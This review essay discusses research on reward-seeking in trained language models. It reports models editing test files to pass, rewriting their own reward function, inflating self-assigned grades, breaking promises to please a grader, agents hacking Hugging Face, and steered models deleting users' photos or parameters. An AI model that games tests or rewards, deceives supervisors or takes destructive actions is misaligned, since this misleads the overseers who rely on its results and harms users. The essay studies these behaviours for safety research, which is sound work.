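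The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to this rate, perhaps because the model already expected it. Almost all the change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions. The researchers suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made any model think about it more. That would affect both copies, so the difference between the copies is better evidence than either figure alone.

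These results count against the idea that training with reward produces only habits. Unlike the robot that kept crossing the rough ground after its reward had stopped, the late o3 checkpoint had information about reward, and that information greatly changed its behavior.

However, the test doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. To separate them, we might teach both copies that the developers will delete the model after this task, whatever its score. A model that wanted approval only to protect its future would then have less reason to seek it.

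The study also covers only one training run, and the checkpoints don't show how o3 behaves after safety training. Training a model on documents may change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, so a small gap may mean only that the model did not recall them.

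### Does cheating make a model care about the grader?

Redwood Research trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. This is reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the tests produce the reward, but training had also directly rewarded the edits.

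Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing tests. For one style choice on short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. That version seems to have learned something more general than a trick for passing tests. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 points to 15, although it had learned to cheat in the same way. Kimi's result fits Turner's claim that a model can cheat without acting for the sake of reward. But the documents were all about OpenAI, and Kimi comes from a different developer, so they may have influenced it less.

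A model may be able to predict well what its evaluator will accept without using that ability to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures the ability and the cheating separately. Training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters appears to strengthen the ability, while safety training can partly suppress the cheating. If so, a model that has stopped cheating may still have the ability to cheat.

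Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside models, reported by the AI company Anthropic for two of its Claude models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it to earn reward.

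OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked.

### Rewriting the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a more direct way to raise its reward. They first trained it on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. They then gave it a task in which it could rewrite its own reward function, which they had never trained it to do. By Turner's count, the model rewrote the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

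The model almost never took the opportunity, which Turner thinks supports his prediction. The low rate is good evidence that the model did not reliably seek reward by every available means. It is weaker evidence about what the model wanted, because a model that wanted reward but never thought of editing the function would also not have edited it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) regards the result as weak evidence that models can go from simple cheating to tampering. Neither retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. But the researchers had designed the series of tasks to encourage cheating, and models may not encounter anything like it in ordinary training.

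### Models that mark their own work

A model whose trainers let it choose its own reward can raise that reward without tampering with anything. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this case with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles. In one condition, a model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of the answer's quality. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

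Africa and Ting prove that an agent maximising return in the first condition should always give itself the full grade of 1. If an honest grade averages at most r, a grade of 1 gains the agent at least 1 − r on average at that step. The agent loses nothing later, because it can give itself a 1 again at every step.

The trained models came close to this. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the average grade rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside reward. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average quality, reached about 0.92 for summaries when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. More than half of the inflation thus occurred without any reward for it, which suggests that the models were overconfident about their summaries. We can attribute the remaining 0.37 to the reward.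 On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

The training formula explains most of this without assuming that the model desires reward. The grade was the reward, so training made high grades more common. A poor summary graded 0.9 was reinforced as strongly as a good summary with the same grade, so it is not surprising that the model didn't learn to write good ones. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades.

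Changing the rule after training would better test what the models had learned to pursue. Suppose a model learns that high grades no longer count and only correct answers bring reward. If it pursues reward, it should start working on its answers, but if it has only learned to write high grades, it will keep writing them.

### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

Turner has published the conditions under which he would accept that his prediction had failed. There would have to be a credible published result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three of them:

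1. Given a clear choice between more reward without doing the task and doing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. This behaviour came from standard training. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

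None of the results so far meets all three.

| | Late o3 checkpoint | Model that could rewrite its reward | Models that graded themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses reward over the task | Not tested by the promise | No, 8 of about 33,000 trials | Not tested, since they could have both |
| Standard training | Yes, before the documents | No, a series of tasks that invited cheating | No, they set their own reward |
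| Influences the reward signal | No | Yes, in the 8 trials | Yes, through the grade |

The figure of 87 per cent for broken promises is above Turner's threshold but measures something else, because the model didn't have to choose between the task and the reward in that test. It believed that the grader rewarded *finishing* the task, and the supervisor it deceived didn't assign the reward.

Another test by Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. In one example, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. Across their similar tests, the early and late checkpoints chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases, well short of 70.

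The third condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that an agent reliably prefer reward to doing the task. A model that gave even numbers 90 per cent of the time, and behaved similarly in many other tasks, would fit the definition, but it would fail the third condition if it never tried to interfere with the grader. In ordinary use there may be no reward signal for a model to interfere with, so developers may learn more from the odd-number test about how a reward-seeker would treat its users.

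Turner also made a stricter prediction about systems that become reward optimisers through reinforcement learning alone. To refute it, someone would have to show that the model was not just imitating what it had read about reward-seeking AIs, for example by getting the same result from a model that had never read about AI.

### Points against pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues asked whether language models act as if pleasure and pain mattered to them. They told nine models to get as many points as possible in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. When the choice had no other consequences, every model always chose 3. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also cause them brief pain, and varied its stated intensity. In a second experiment, they told the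 models that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

Four of the nine models made a clear trade-off in at least one version of the game. Three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+) mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was mild and mostly avoided it above some level. For GPT-4o, each extra point on a ten-point pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 to about a fifth of what they had been. At that rate, if it chose 3 in 90 per cent of trials at one pain level, it would choose 3 in about 64 per cent of trials one point higher and 26 per cent two points higher.

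This looks equally like Bentham's method, with points and pain on a single scale, and Steiner's climber, who wants the view and gives up once the hardship outweighs the desire. The prompt told the models to get points, so they had a goal other than pleasure. We therefore can't tell from their choices which account fits them better, even if we take the pain seriously.

There are reasons to doubt that pain motivated the models. The researchers did not cause them pain in any known way, and the models only read a sentence about it. They had learned from human writing how people respond to pain, so they could reproduce the pattern without being motivated by pain themselves. The researchers think safety training may also have affected some answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain but ignored the greatest pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the trials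 with "extremely intense" pain, and in one refusal it objected to self-harm. Some models also seemed to misread the scale. For example, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3, the painful option, when the pain was "excruciating".

Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. This leaves open whether those representations motivate the models and whether the models feel anything. The researchers do not claim that any model feels pain. In animals, a similar trade-off counts as some evidence of feeling because they also have nervous systems and an evolutionary history like ours.

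Later studies varied the method. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with scenarios with direct implications for an AI model, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) used the game with numbers to trace how descriptions of pain and pleasure affect a choice inside one model.

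### Changing a model's state without telling it

A model can infer from a description of pain what a person would avoid. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, removed this clue by altering models' internal activity directly. They recorded each model's activity while it read passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as distress and dread. The difference between the average activity for good and bad passages gave them a pattern to add to the model's activity or subtract from it, a method called steering.

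The researchers had the model describe visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it process the text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before asking which zone it would rather continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the intermediate results the model had stored while reading. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model clearly more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Steering with random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects.

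This is similar to an experiment in which an animal learns to prefer the place where it received a drug. But the preference did not depend on whose experience the text described. Steering affected the model's own choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also affected the model's prediction of what someone called Sam would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone. The steering seems mainly to have made the zone itself look good or bad. Motivational hedonism requires a desire for one's own pleasure, and these results give little reason to think the models have one.

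The researchers also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering by applying an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response or clearing one already in place. It cleared strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with 4 or 5 per cent for positive steering and 7 per cent for random patterns. It rarely gave itself positive steering. After experiencing the strongest dose, it used the tool in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 per cent in conversations with no earlier steering. A model that generally sought positive states should have used the tool much more, as Ring and Orseau's reward agent uses the delusion box.

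In one conversation, the model cleared negative steering and, in the same turn, wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences. Such a denial is weak evidence either way, since training shapes what models write about themselves. Berg and Kaiser found that steering began to affect choice strongly only when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. During that training, the model may have learned to associate positive patterns with preferred answers. This explanation doesn't require feeling, but it doesn't rule it out either, since, as they point out, animals also learn from reward to seek some states and avoid others.

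A related experiment shows why we should be careful about calling such a pattern "pain". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a pattern in 25 models that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger and similar states. It responded when a conversation directed harm at the model, but not when the user was suffering. Versions of the Qwen 2.5 model steered with this pattern pressed buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's parameters or their own in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. They did this even when the button offered no relief, so the behaviour doesn't look like an animal's attempt to end its pain. When the largest steered model reported in the paper had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded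 that the pattern mostly disrupts a model's usual avoidance of harm and does less to make it try to escape.
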